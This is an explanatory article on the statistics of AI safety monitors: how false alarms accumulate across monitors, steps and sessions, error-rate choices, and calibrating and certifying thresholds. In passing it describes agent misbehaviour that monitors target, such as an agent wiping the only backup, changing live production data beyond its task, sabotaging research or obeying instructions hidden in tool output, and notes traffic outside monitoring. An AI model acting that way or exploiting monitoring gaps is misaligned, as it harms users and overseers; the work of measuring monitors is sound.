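# Combining error guarantees across many simultaneous AI safety monitors

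## What safety monitors do, and how their errors add up

A safety monitor is an automated detector that scores an AI system's behaviour and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Companies use monitors on AI systems that write code, answer customers or run commands on a computer. Some monitors are language models that read what another model wrote and did. Others are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, or lists of suspicious patterns. One monitor may look for leaked passwords, another for deleted files, another for false reports that a job is finished. An alarm can halt the system or send the case to a slower, better monitor or a human reviewer.

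Every monitor makes some mistakes, and a busy system gives it many chances to make them. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. If each test has a small chance of a wrong result, anyone who runs enough tests is almost certain to get at least one. The problem drew wide attention in the 1950s through the work of John Tukey and Henry Scheffé, when a typical experiment involved a modest number of comparisons. Geneticists later had to handle tens of thousands of tests at once. A medium-sized AI deployment can produce millions of tests a day, and the testing has no set end at which to total the errors.

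### A single check

Suppose a user asks a coding agent (an AI system that runs commands on a computer by itself) to free up disk space. The whole task, from the request to the last command, is one session, and each command or reply is a step. A monitor for destructive deletions gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.9. A check is one monitor scoring one step.

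At step 12 the agent deletes a 40-gigabyte folder. The score is 0.94 and the monitor raises an alarm. The folder held temporary files that the user wanted deleted, so this is a false alarm, meaning an alarm on acceptable behaviour. At step 31 the agent runs an ordinary-looking script that wipes the only backup. The score is 0.35 and the monitor raises no alarm. This is a miss, meaning bad behaviour that the monitor fails to flag.

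The operator could avoid the false alarm by raising the threshold to 0.95, or avoid the miss by lowering it to 0.3, but no single threshold avoids both. At 0.3, many ordinary steps would also set off alarms.

The null hypothesis of a check is that the behaviour being checked is acceptable. The false alarm rate, written *a*, is the probability that a check raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that a check raises an alarm when the behaviour is bad, so the miss rate is one minus the power.

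Different monitors score on different scales, so 0.94 from one may be more alarming than 0.99 from another. P-values put these scores on a common scale. When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value falls at or below any level *a* with probability at most *a*. If 2 in every 1,000 acceptable steps score 0.94 or higher on the deletion monitor, a score of 0.94 has a p-value of 0.002. An operator who raises an alarm only when the p-value is 0.001 or less gets a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%, whatever the monitor's original scale. The chance that a step with a p-value of 0.002 is acceptable also depends on how common bad behaviour is, so it is not necessarily 0.2%. If nearly all steps are fine, most steps with that p-value may be fine too.

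Real monitors differ widely in both error rates. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents that go rogue, reports 95.4% power and a 5.6% false alarm rate for a monitor built on a language model. StaticGuard, another monitor in the study, had 86% power and a 78% false alarm rate. Its power is only eight percentage points higher than that of a device that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random 78% of the time.

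A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the score it compares with the threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested the same monitoring methods with two scores for a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. One score came from a separate model trained to grade each step of the reasoning, and the other from the generating model's confidence in its own words. With false alarms on roughly 30% of the correct solutions, monitors using the grader's score caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while monitors using the confidence score caught about half. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so an operator who wants to reduce both needs a better score.

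### A thousand checks in a session

A hypothetical deployment has 20 monitors, each for a different kind of bad behaviour. A session has 50 steps, and every monitor checks every step. The system handles 10,000 sessions a day, and the human reviewers can read 100 flagged sessions a day. Each check has a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

The number of checks is the product of the numbers of monitors, steps and sessions. Twenty monitors on 50 steps make 1,000 checks in a session, so 10,000 sessions a day make 10 million checks a day, or 300 million in a 30-day month. The operator chooses the number of monitors, and each new one adds 500,000 checks a day. The number of steps is harder to limit because it grows whenever the AI system takes on longer tasks, and the later checks are repeated looks at the same unfinished session. The number of sessions grows with the product's success. Monitors and steps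 together determine how likely a session is to raise a false alarm, and the number of sessions determines how many such cases reviewers receive.

To find the chance that a good session draws at least one false alarm, it is easiest to start from the chance that it draws none. One check stays silent on acceptable behaviour with probability 1 − a. If the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others, the probability that all *m* of them stay silent is that number multiplied by itself *m* times, (1 − a)^m. The chance of at least one false alarm is whatever remains:

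1 − (1 − a)^m

The chance of at least one false alarm in a good session is 4.9% for one monitor over 50 steps. For all 20 monitors, *m* = 1,000 and the chance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. When *a* is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−ma), so the chance depends almost entirely on the product of *m* and *a*, which is 1 here. If sessions grew to 150 steps, the product would be 3, and 95% of good sessions would trigger an alarm.

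So the same monitors have a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check and 63% per session. Readers need to know which of the two a claimed error rate refers to. Schirmer and colleagues define theirs per sequence, which corresponds to a session, as the probability that an alarm goes off at any step, given that the whole sequence is safe. A vendor's per-check rate may be far lower than a per-session rate quoted for another product, even if the vendor's product raises far more false alarms.

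Even if each monitor has a low false-alarm rate per session, false alarms add up across monitors. If *StepShield*'s 5.6% false-alarm rate applies per session, 20 monitors with the same rate, each looking for something different and erring independently, would together flag 68% of good sessions.

At 63%, the monitors flag about 6,300 sessions a day, and reviewers can read only 100 of them. If ten of the day's sessions are actually bad and the monitors flag all ten, reviewers who pick flagged sessions at random will find a bad one about once every six days. Nearly all the bad behaviour therefore goes unseen by any human, even though the monitors flagged all of it.

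### When the errors come together

The 63% figure assumes that the checks are independent, which is unlikely here. Checks within a session share most of their input. In one of the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the scoring model received the entire conversation so far at every turn, so its input at turn 10 included everything from turn 9. Different monitors may also share weaknesses. Two monitors built on the same language model will probably both flag the same odd but harmless command.

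The expected number of false alarms in a good session is the same whether or not the checks depend on one another. Let N be the number of false alarms in such a session. N is a sum of *m* parts, one for each check, and each part is 1 if that check raises a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Each part has average *a*, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts are dependent, so the expected value of N is *m* × *a*. In the invented deployment, that is an average of one false alarm per session and about 10,000 a day.

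A bound on the chance of at least one false alarm follows from the same count. Whenever a session has a false alarm, N is at least 1, so the probability of that happening cannot be larger than the average of N. Hence

P(at least one false alarm) ≤ m × a

This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, and it holds whether or not the checks are independent. With m = 1,000 and a = 0.1%, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound becomes informative when the product ma is small. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 per check, it gives 1% per session, while the formula for independent checks gives 0.995%. Even if the checks are independent, an operator in that range loses almost nothing by not assuming so. The Bonferroni correction fixes the total false alarm probability first and divides it among the checks.

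If the monitors have different false alarm rates, the bound is the sum of those rates. Suppose 19 of the 20 monitors have a false alarm rate of 0.01% per check and the last one has a rate of 2%. Over a 50-step session, the 19 monitors together contribute 0.095 expected false alarms, and the last one contributes 1. An operator who wants fewer false alarms should start with that monitor, since lowering the rates of the other 19 would hardly help.

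Dependence does change how the false alarms are spread. In the table, the false alarm rate is still 0.1% per check, and all 10,000 sessions are assumed to be good.

| How the false alarms fall | Good sessions with at least one | Sessions flagged per day | Alarms per flagged session | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same session | 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| All checks independent | 63% | 6,323 | 1.6 | 10,000 |
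| All 20 monitors always err on the same steps, and steps are independent | 4.9% | 488 | 20.5 | 10,000 |
| All 1,000 checks in a session err together | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The expected number of false alarms per day is the same in every row, but the share of good sessions affected ranges from one in a thousand to all of them. Because the reviewers read sessions, they have less to read when the monitors' errors overlap. 488 sessions is far fewer than 6,323, though it is still nearly five times what they can read. An operator cannot tell which row applies from the monitors' separate false alarm rates without data on how often the monitors err together. A change to the AI system or its users could alter that pattern without changing any of the separate rates.

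Errors can also cluster across sessions. If all 10 million daily checks were independent, the number of false alarms would rarely differ from 10,000 by more than about 200. But if a popular software tool changes its log format and one monitor flags the new format as suspicious, thousands of sessions may trigger the same false alarm on the same afternoon. An average of 10,000 a day can therefore include many quiet days and a few with far more alarms, when reviewers with a fixed daily capacity will fall behind.

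### The scale of a real system

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session after it ended, including the agent's private reasoning and tool use, and graded anything suspicious by severity. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level.

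Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. At that rate, the invented deployment would have one alert every two days, compared with 6,323 flagged sessions a day under independence. False alerts cannot outnumber all alerts, so at most about 0.005% of sessions had a false moderate alert. To guarantee that limit using the union bound, with 1,000 checks per session, each check would need a false alarm rate of one in 20 million.

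Part of the gap probably comes from the design. A monitor that reads a finished session once has one chance to raise a false alarm on it, while a monitor that reads every step has 50. However, the review arrives up to 30 minutes after the session ends, when any harm may already be done. Severity grading also matters, because counting only alerts above a certain level has the same effect as a high threshold.

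OpenAI uses several different monitors, including older models, to review each session. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists four layers that come before the human response: probes on the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The number of chances for error therefore depends on how many of these layers review a given session and which of them can raise an alarm alone.

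Monitors miss any misbehavior in sessions they don't read, though those sessions also produce no false alarms. According to the March account, less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the system's reach, mostly in custom or local setups. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports estimates from outside reviewers who examined OpenAI's monitoring that summer. They estimated that 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex coding agents was eligible for monitoring, but only 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from its strongest models.

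The March account gives no measured miss rate. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said that it could not yet measure one with confidence on open-ended real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted tests. As indirect evidence, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported on their own, along with others that nobody had reported, and had a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. But employees can report only what they notice, and OpenAI called the sabotage test easier in several respects than real use. A thousand alerts in tens of millions of sessions could come from an excellent monitor and well-behaved agents, or from a monitor with a threshold so high that it misses most of what goes wrong.

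## Choosing which error to bound, and over what period

An operator with 6,323 flagged sessions a day has to decide whether to limit the chance of any false alarm, the number of false alarms, or the share of alarms that are false. A threshold that keeps one of these low can leave another very high.

### Three ways to count false alarms

A family is the set of checks over which the operator counts one total error. Let V be the number of false alarms in the family and R the number of all alarms, true and false. The operator can read R off a dashboard, but V stays unknown until someone investigates every alarm. With E for the average over many repetitions and P for probability, the three error rates are:

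- per-family error rate = E[V]
- family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)
- false discovery rate = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The max(R, 1) sets the share to zero when there are no alarms. Suppose a family produces four alarms and three are false. The count is 3, the answer to "was there at least one?" is 1 (for yes), and the false share is 0.75. The share can never exceed 1, and it is zero unless V is at least 1, so the three numbers always fall in this order. Averaging keeps the order:

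false discovery rate ≤ family-wise error rate ≤ per-family error rate

If all the behaviour is acceptable, every alarm is false and V equals R. The false share is then 1 whenever there is any alarm and 0 otherwise, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate is lenient only when there is plenty of bad behaviour to find. Periods with no bad behaviour are common in safety monitoring. If one session in 10,000 is bad, about 37% of days in the invented deployment contain no bad session. On those days, a method that holds the false discovery rate at 10% for any mix of good and bad sessions must keep the chance of any false flag among the day's 10,000 sessions at 10% or less.

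*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) describes bounding the per-family error rate as very conservative. This is true if an operator puts the same 5% limit on all three rates, but the per-family error rate is a count of errors, so the operator can instead limit it to 100 a day.

### Matching the error to the action

Rosenblatt (2013), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates*, retells John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Which error rate the psychologist should bound depends on how the tests will be used. If they will diagnose patients, even one useless test is unacceptable, so the psychologist should bound the family-wise error rate. If they only suggest personality differences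 between groups, a few mistakes among many real findings do little harm, so bounding the false discovery rate is enough.

According to Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, the per-family rate suits cases where each additional false positive does further harm, and the family-wise rate suits cases where the first one does most of the harm.

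A reviewer needs a few minutes to read each flagged session, and every additional false flag adds about the same amount of time. The operator should therefore bound the expected number of false flags per day.

Pausing an agent is harder to classify because the harm depends on what happens next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If 50 harmless actions in a session reach the monitor and its errors are independent, 18% of good sessions will have at least one false block. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way, so a false block typically leads to one retry, and the expected count of 0.2 false blocks per session describes the harm better than the 18% does. If a block ended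 the session, the 18% would be the figure to bound.

The agent stops for human input only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. With a rule like this, the error to bound is the probability of *k* or more false alarms. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* develops this kind of bound for cases where a few errors are tolerable. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would stop about three good sessions in a million. The true figure is probably much higher, because an agent's second attempt often resembles its first.

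A user's risk of being wrongly blocked accumulates over all their sessions. Someone with 250 benign sessions a year and a 1% chance of a false block in each has a 92% chance of being blocked at least once. To hold that chance to 1% a year, the rate per session must be 0.004%. A bound on the share of blocks that are mistaken protects users less than it appears to. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 under all its policies, including its rules on supported regions. If 1% of bans on that scale were mistaken, 114,000 accounts would be wrongly closed in half a year.

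When an operator reports incidents to a regulator or a customer, the first false report causes most of the harm, so the family-wise error rate over a long period is the natural choice. The invented deployment handles 3.65 million sessions a year, so a 1% chance of any false report in a year would allow one false report per 365 million good sessions. To meet that limit, the operator would need people to confirm each case before reporting it.

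### From 100 reviews a day to 1% per session

Reviewers can read 100 of the day's 10,000 sessions, and nearly all sessions are good. To keep the average number of false flags within that capacity, the probability of flagging a good session can be at most 100 / 10,000, or 1%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also bases the false-flag rate on review capacity, and the operator sets the threshold using only scores on harmless traffic. The benchmark allows a rate of 10%, which would send about 1,000 good sessions a day to reviewers in our invented deployment.

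This target combines two error rates. A reviewer reads a flagged session once, however many alarms it raised, so the relevant quantity within a session is the chance of at least one false alarm. Across the day, it is the expected number of sessions with a false alarm. *Statistical Principles for Platform Trials* (2023), on medical trials that test several treatments under one protocol, recommends a similar approach, with one error limit within each study and another across studies. Here, a family-wise error rate of 1% per session gives a per-family error rate of 100 false flags per day, even if errors in different sessions are related.

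With an average of 100, the reviewers would still have more than they can handle on nearly half of all days. If sessions are independent, a target of 0.8% would lower the average to 80 and the share of overloaded days to about one in 80. If errors cluster, the average would have to be lower still.

### Step, session, day or whole deployment

The union bound turns 1% per session into a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 per check. The table shows the effect of that setting across different families, assuming all behaviour is acceptable and all checks are independent.

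| Family | Checks | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| One session | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| One day | 10 million | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | 300 million | 3,000 | Almost 100% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.98% of good steps pass without a false alarm, and the customer would still get 100 false alarms a day. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a day to 1% would require a false alarm rate of one in a billion per check.

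An error rate per check is even easier to lower artificially. Rosenblatt notes that a brain researcher can lower the error rate per comparison by including the air around the patient's head in the scan, since those tests increase the denominator but add few errors. Similarly, an operator can lower the rate per check by checking thousands of trivial file listings, without removing any false alarms.

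A sensible family contains all the checks that can trigger the same action, over the period in which the burden of that action accumulates. That period is a day for a review queue, a session for an agent that halts at the first alarm, and perhaps a year per user for account bans. If a deployment has no planned end, a fixed threshold can't usefully limit the family-wise error rate, because the chance of at least one false alarm climbs towards 100%. Operators can instead limit false alarms per day or set a minimum average run length, which is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed.

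The operator has to fix the family of checks before seeing any results. Suppose the deletion monitor gives a step a p-value of 0.0004, and the operator allows a 1% chance of a false alarm per family. If the family is the 20 checks on that step, the threshold for each check is 0.0005 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the family is the session's 1,000 checks, the threshold is 0.00001 and the monitor raises no alarm. An operator who chooses the family after seeing the p-value can get either result, so the chance of a false alarm is no longer limited to 1%. Lazic finds that scientists have the same freedom, and that splitting tests into many small families appears to be standard practice, although it weakens error control.

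Splitting also inflates the false discovery rate. Rosenblatt gives an approximation by Daniel Yekutieli, valid in some cases, for a researcher who runs *k* separate experiments, each with its false discovery rate held at α, and makes D discoveries in all:

overall false discovery rate ≈ α × (D + k) / (D + 1)

If each of the 20 monitors keeps its own rate at 10%, the overall rate is about 11% when they raise 200 alarms in total, but about 42% when they raise only five. Separate budgets therefore increase the overall rate most when alarms are rare, as they should be in a well-behaved deployment.

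### Why most flags can be false

A false-flag rate of 1% per session sounds strict, but it says nothing about how many flags are true. That depends on the base rate, the proportion of sessions that are bad. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the power per session and *f* the false-flag rate. Then

share of flags that are true = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If one session in 10,000 is bad and power is 80%, the hypothetical deployment gets 0.8 true flags and about 100 false ones a day, so about 0.8% of its flags are true (0.8 / 100.8).

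The same calculation applies to human auditors. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors who read records of research work flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones, where a flag means a credence of at least 50% that the assignment was sabotaged. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors behaved the same way, which they might not, 1.6% of their flags would be right. This effect is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain a much larger share of bad cases than real traffic does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict bad behaviour, therefore applies the formula above at a realistic base rate instead of reporting the share of true flags in its own data.

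For half of the flags to be true, false flags must be as common as true ones:

(1 − p)f = pt, so f = pt / (1 − p) = 0.0001 × 0.8 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.008%

The required false-alarm rate of 0.008%, or about one in 12,500 checks, is 125 times stricter than 1%. A rate this low appears achievable. IT Brief UK reported that moderate alerts in OpenAI's internal monitoring came to at most about 0.005% of sessions, though the miss rate is unknown. The calculation assumes that power stays at 80% as the threshold rises. If power fell to 40%, the required rate would halve to 0.004%.

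The 50% here is the long-run share of flags that are false, E[V] / E[R]. If flags arrive independently, the daily false discovery rate would be nearer 40%, because about one day in five would have no flags and count as zero.

Whether an operator should want half the flags to be true again depends on the action a flag triggers. At a false-positive rate of 0.008%, reviewers would receive fewer than two sessions a day and leave 98 review slots unused, and the higher threshold would let more bad sessions through. With reviewers to spare, 1% is the better setting, provided that they stay alert through about 125 false flags for every true one. They may not, since Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests and that people who approve that often stop paying close attention. If a flag blocked the user automatically, a 1% rate would block about 125 innocent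 users for each guilty one.

### Any monitor or every monitor

Some combinations of tests need no correction. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that when one test alone determines a decision, its error rate does not depend on how many other tests are run. For example, if an alarm from the password monitor only masks the password, the chance of masking one wrongly is that monitor's false alarm rate. All such interventions still affect the user, so the operator should track their expected total.

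Error limits need correcting for multiple tests when any one of several results can trigger a shared decision. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, illustrates this with product experiments at Spotify. A change ships only if at least one success metric improves and tests show that no guardrail metric, such as podcast listening, has got much worse. Each success metric adds a chance of shipping a useless change, so the experimenter divides the permitted error among them. Guardrails don't need a share because adding one can only make a change harder to ship. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, a 5% limit therefore becomes 2.5% per success metric, rather than the 0.4% that would come from dividing by all 12 metrics.

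*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives a one-line proof for the guardrails. If one guardrail has deteriorated, all of them can pass only if that one passes, so the chance of a false pass overall is no larger than the chance that this one test falsely passes.

In safety monitoring, "alarm if any monitor fires" and "clear only if every monitor passes" are the same rule, and its two errors behave differently. On a good session, the monitors' chances of a false alarm add up. A session in which the agent wipes a backup is cleared only if the deletion monitor passes it. If that monitor misses 20% of such sessions, the chance of a false clearance is at most 20%, whatever the other 19 do. (How far below 20% it falls depends on whether the monitors miss the same things.)

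Requiring every monitor to fire before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but increases misses. Anthropic's coding monitor blocks an action only if a quick filter flags it and a slower second stage confirms the flag. The second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised misses on a small set of real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that ten independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed less than 11% of the time.

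Safety monitors resemble Spotify's guardrails but need a correction that guardrails don't. Spotify ships a change only when every guardrail passes, whereas an AI session continues by default and any monitor can interrupt it. Interrupting a session is more like aborting an experiment, for which Schultzberg says the correction must cover all metrics. An operator who wants to limit false alarms per session therefore has to count all 20 monitors and all 50 steps.

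The harm from errors differs too. Schultzberg prefers the family-wise error rate to the false discovery rate for product launches because a false positive means shipping a feature that does nothing, and cites an estimate that about 70% of tested effects are null. In the invented deployment, 99.99% of sessions are good, which makes false positives an even bigger concern. But Schultzberg also says strict thresholds are worthwhile when a false positive does much more harm than a miss. That may be true for a ban or an incident report. In a review queue, a false flag wastes a few minutes, while a company may lose its only backup because of a miss.

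## Measuring each monitor's false alarm rate

An operator who allows false flags on 1% of good sessions and divides that allowance equally among 20 monitors gives each one 0.05% per session, or 0.001% per check. The union bound adds up the monitors' real false alarm rates, which may differ from what the operator believes. If each monitor's real rate is 0.075% per session, the bound on the total is 1.5%, and reviewers may get 150 false flags a day instead of 100. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes the same problem in email screening, where analysts receive 500 legitimate emails a day at a false alarm rate of 1% and 750 at 1.5%. The operator therefore has to measure each monitor's rate before combining the monitors' guarantees.

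### Scores that look like probabilities

Many monitors output a score between 0 and 1. Setting the threshold at 0.9 doesn't limit false alarms to 10%, even if the scores are accurate probabilities. For example, a benchmark might have 500 bad and 500 good sessions, and a monitor might give a score of 0.9 to all the bad ones and 56 of the good ones. About 90% of the sessions with that score are bad, so the score is accurate. But the monitor has flagged 56 of the 500 good sessions, a false alarm rate of 11%. At that rate, it would flag about 1,100 good sessions a day in the invented deployment.

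The scores are often inaccurate as well. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers it tested for unsafe text, gave less reliable confidence estimates than LLaDA-Guard. Engineers can adjust the scores with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, or isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies. According to *ConformalGuard*, both methods improve the probabilities on average, but neither guarantees a false alarm rate at a given threshold.

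Different models also use the same scale differently. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 language models rate the severity of problems in coding sessions from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent saved a website token that was public by design, which a more elaborate grading process rated 2. Sonnet 4.6 also gave it a 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. In another, an agent asked to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference rating was 8, GPT-5.5 gave 7 and Sonnet 4.6 gave 2. With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would raise an alarm on both sessions and Sonnet 4.6 on neither. (The reference ratings also came from language models, so they are not the last word on severity.)

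Thresholds don't carry over from one model to another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave a 2% false alarm rate varied more than threefold across the models.

### Setting and testing a threshold

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, argues that testing is the only way to support a calibration claim for a learned system, because nothing in its construction guarantees one. For a safety monitor, the test has four steps:

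1. Finish training the monitor, then collect acceptable sessions from the real deployment that played no part in the training.
2. Split them at random into a calibration set and a held-out set.
3. Set the threshold using only the calibration set.
4. Run the monitor on the held-out set with that threshold and count the false alarms.

The sessions should come from real traffic, because a threshold that looks right on curated harmless prompts may give a very different false alarm rate on real users (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests detectors of cyber misuse on both short harmless prompts and very long ones, which are built from coding users' traffic and average more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments).

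To label a random sample of sessions, reviewers mainly need to read the ones with the highest scores. If one session in 10,000 is bad, a sample of a few thousand contains hardly any bad ones, and those with low scores barely affect the result. The highest-scoring sessions matter because, at strict levels, a single session can determine the threshold. A sample of 1,999 sessions has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad session, and if that session has the top score, the threshold will be too high to catch others like it. Reviewers should remove only sessions that are actually bad. If they also remove odd but acceptable ones, the threshold will be too low, and similar sessions will set off false alarms later.

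### The conformal p-value

The conformal p-value turns any score into a p-value by ranking it among calibration scores. With *n* acceptable calibration sessions, and higher scores meaning more suspicious behaviour, the p-value of a new session is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose n is 1,999 and a new session scores 0.94. If nine calibration sessions scored 0.94 or higher, the p-value is 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%. If none did, it is 1 / 2,000, or 0.05%.

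The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration sessions and the new acceptable session are equally likely to appear in any order. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this, but drift after calibration violates it. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top *k* with probability *k* / (*n* + 1). Ties can only make the p-value larger, so they cannot raise the false alarm rate.

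With n calibration sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1). A level of 0.05% therefore needs at least 1,999 sessions, and a level of 0.001% needs at least 99,999. With 1,000 sessions and a level of 0.05%, the monitor could never raise an alarm, however bad the behaviour.

This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this is little comfort to someone who has only one. For scores without ties, they give the distribution of the real false alarm rate at level *a*:

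real false alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k is (n + 1)a rounded down

At a target false alarm rate of 0.05% with 1,999 sessions, k is 1. The actual rate averages exactly 0.05% across operators, but about 37% of them would get a higher rate, and one in 20 would get more than 0.15%, three times the target. The relative spread is roughly 1 / √k, so reducing it to 10% takes about 200,000 sessions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) set each threshold from only 50 quiet streams of data and found false alarm rates from 2% to 10% across classifiers, but it did not test whether noisy thresholds caused the difference.

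P-values computed from the same calibration set are also dependent on each other. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new session looks more suspicious. The union bound still holds under this dependence, but some methods of pooling p-values don't. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of independent p-values, can fail badly when the p-values share a calibration set. If an operator used it to pool a day's 10,000 sessions, with 1,999 calibration sessions, and tested at the 5% level whether any session was bad, their large-sample formula gives a false alarm on about 25% of days with no bad sessions.

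### How many sessions a certificate takes

To vouch for a particular threshold, the operator needs the exact binomial bound. If the real false alarm rate is *f*, the probability of no false alarms in *n* independent held-out sessions is (1 − f)^n. For a rate of 0.05%, this falls to 5% at about 5,990 sessions. So if a monitor raises no false alarm on 5,990 acceptable sessions, the operator can certify a rate of at most 0.05% with 95% confidence. For a limit *a* and an accepted risk δ of a wrong certificate, the number of sessions is

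n ≥ log δ / log(1 − a)

To certify 20 monitors together, the operator divides the 5% risk equally among them, leaving 0.25% for each. Certifying a monitor at that level takes about 11,980 sessions. The same sessions can be used for all 20 monitors, because the union bound holds even when their results are statistically dependent.

| Limit on the false alarm rate | Fewest sessions for a conformal p-value this small | To certify one monitor | To certify 20 monitors together |
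|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 597 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 | 11,980 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 299,572 | 599,144 |

The last two columns assume 95% confidence and no false alarms, but even a good monitor may raise one. A monitor with a true false alarm rate of 0.01%, one-fifth of the maximum allowed, has only a 55% chance of completing 5,990 sessions without one. If the operator decides in advance to tolerate one false alarm, the test needs about 9,500 sessions, and that monitor's chance of passing rises to about 75%. Even if 20 monitors each have a true rate of 0.001% and err independently, there is only a 9% chance that all of them complete 11,980 sessions without a false alarm.

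An operator who cares only about the total false alarm rate can test it directly by counting the good sessions that at least one monitor flags. One day's 10,000 sessions are enough to certify a total of at most 1% if no more than about 80 of them are false flags, and reviewers can read that many in a day. This certificate covers only that exact set of monitors and thresholds, so separate certificates for each monitor remain useful when the operator replaces one.

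Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the formula to decide whether a calibration set is large enough to set a threshold. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, the formula requires 29 sessions to certify it at a 10% limit and 95% confidence without a held-out set. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent acceptable cases, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), on monitors for robots, also uses exact binomial tests and returns no threshold if none passes.

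A held-out set is still useful because a certificate depends on new sessions resembling the calibration sessions. In another of Gao's experiments, a monitor used a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. With 100 acceptable calibration cases, Gao certified a false alarm rate of at most 8.9%. On 75 acceptable test cases with different user tasks, the monitor raised 14 false alarms, a rate of 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2%.

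### Why steps don't count as separate samples

With 50 steps per session, 120 sessions contain 6,000 steps, but the operator can't treat these as 6,000 independent samples when certifying a rate of 0.05% per step. Steps in a session share the same user, files and conversation history, and something unusual in any of these can set off the monitor at every step. Suppose that happens in one session in 200. The false alarm rate per step is then 0.5%, ten times the limit, yet there is a 55% chance that none of the 120 sessions is affected. The operator would then wrongly certify the monitor more than half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

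For a false alarm rate per check, the safe method is to draw one random step from each session, so a rate of 0.001% needs 99,999 sessions rather than 2,000. Setting the threshold on whole sessions, using only the highest score from each, needs far fewer.

Sessions can be related too. In Gao's experiment with 23 calibration cases, the test set had 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but the runs came from a small number of task templates, and only 28 templates supplied examples of acceptable behaviour. Likewise, if a customer's script starts the same job every night, the operator may learn little more from a thousand of its sessions than from one.

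### Monitors that never raised an alarm

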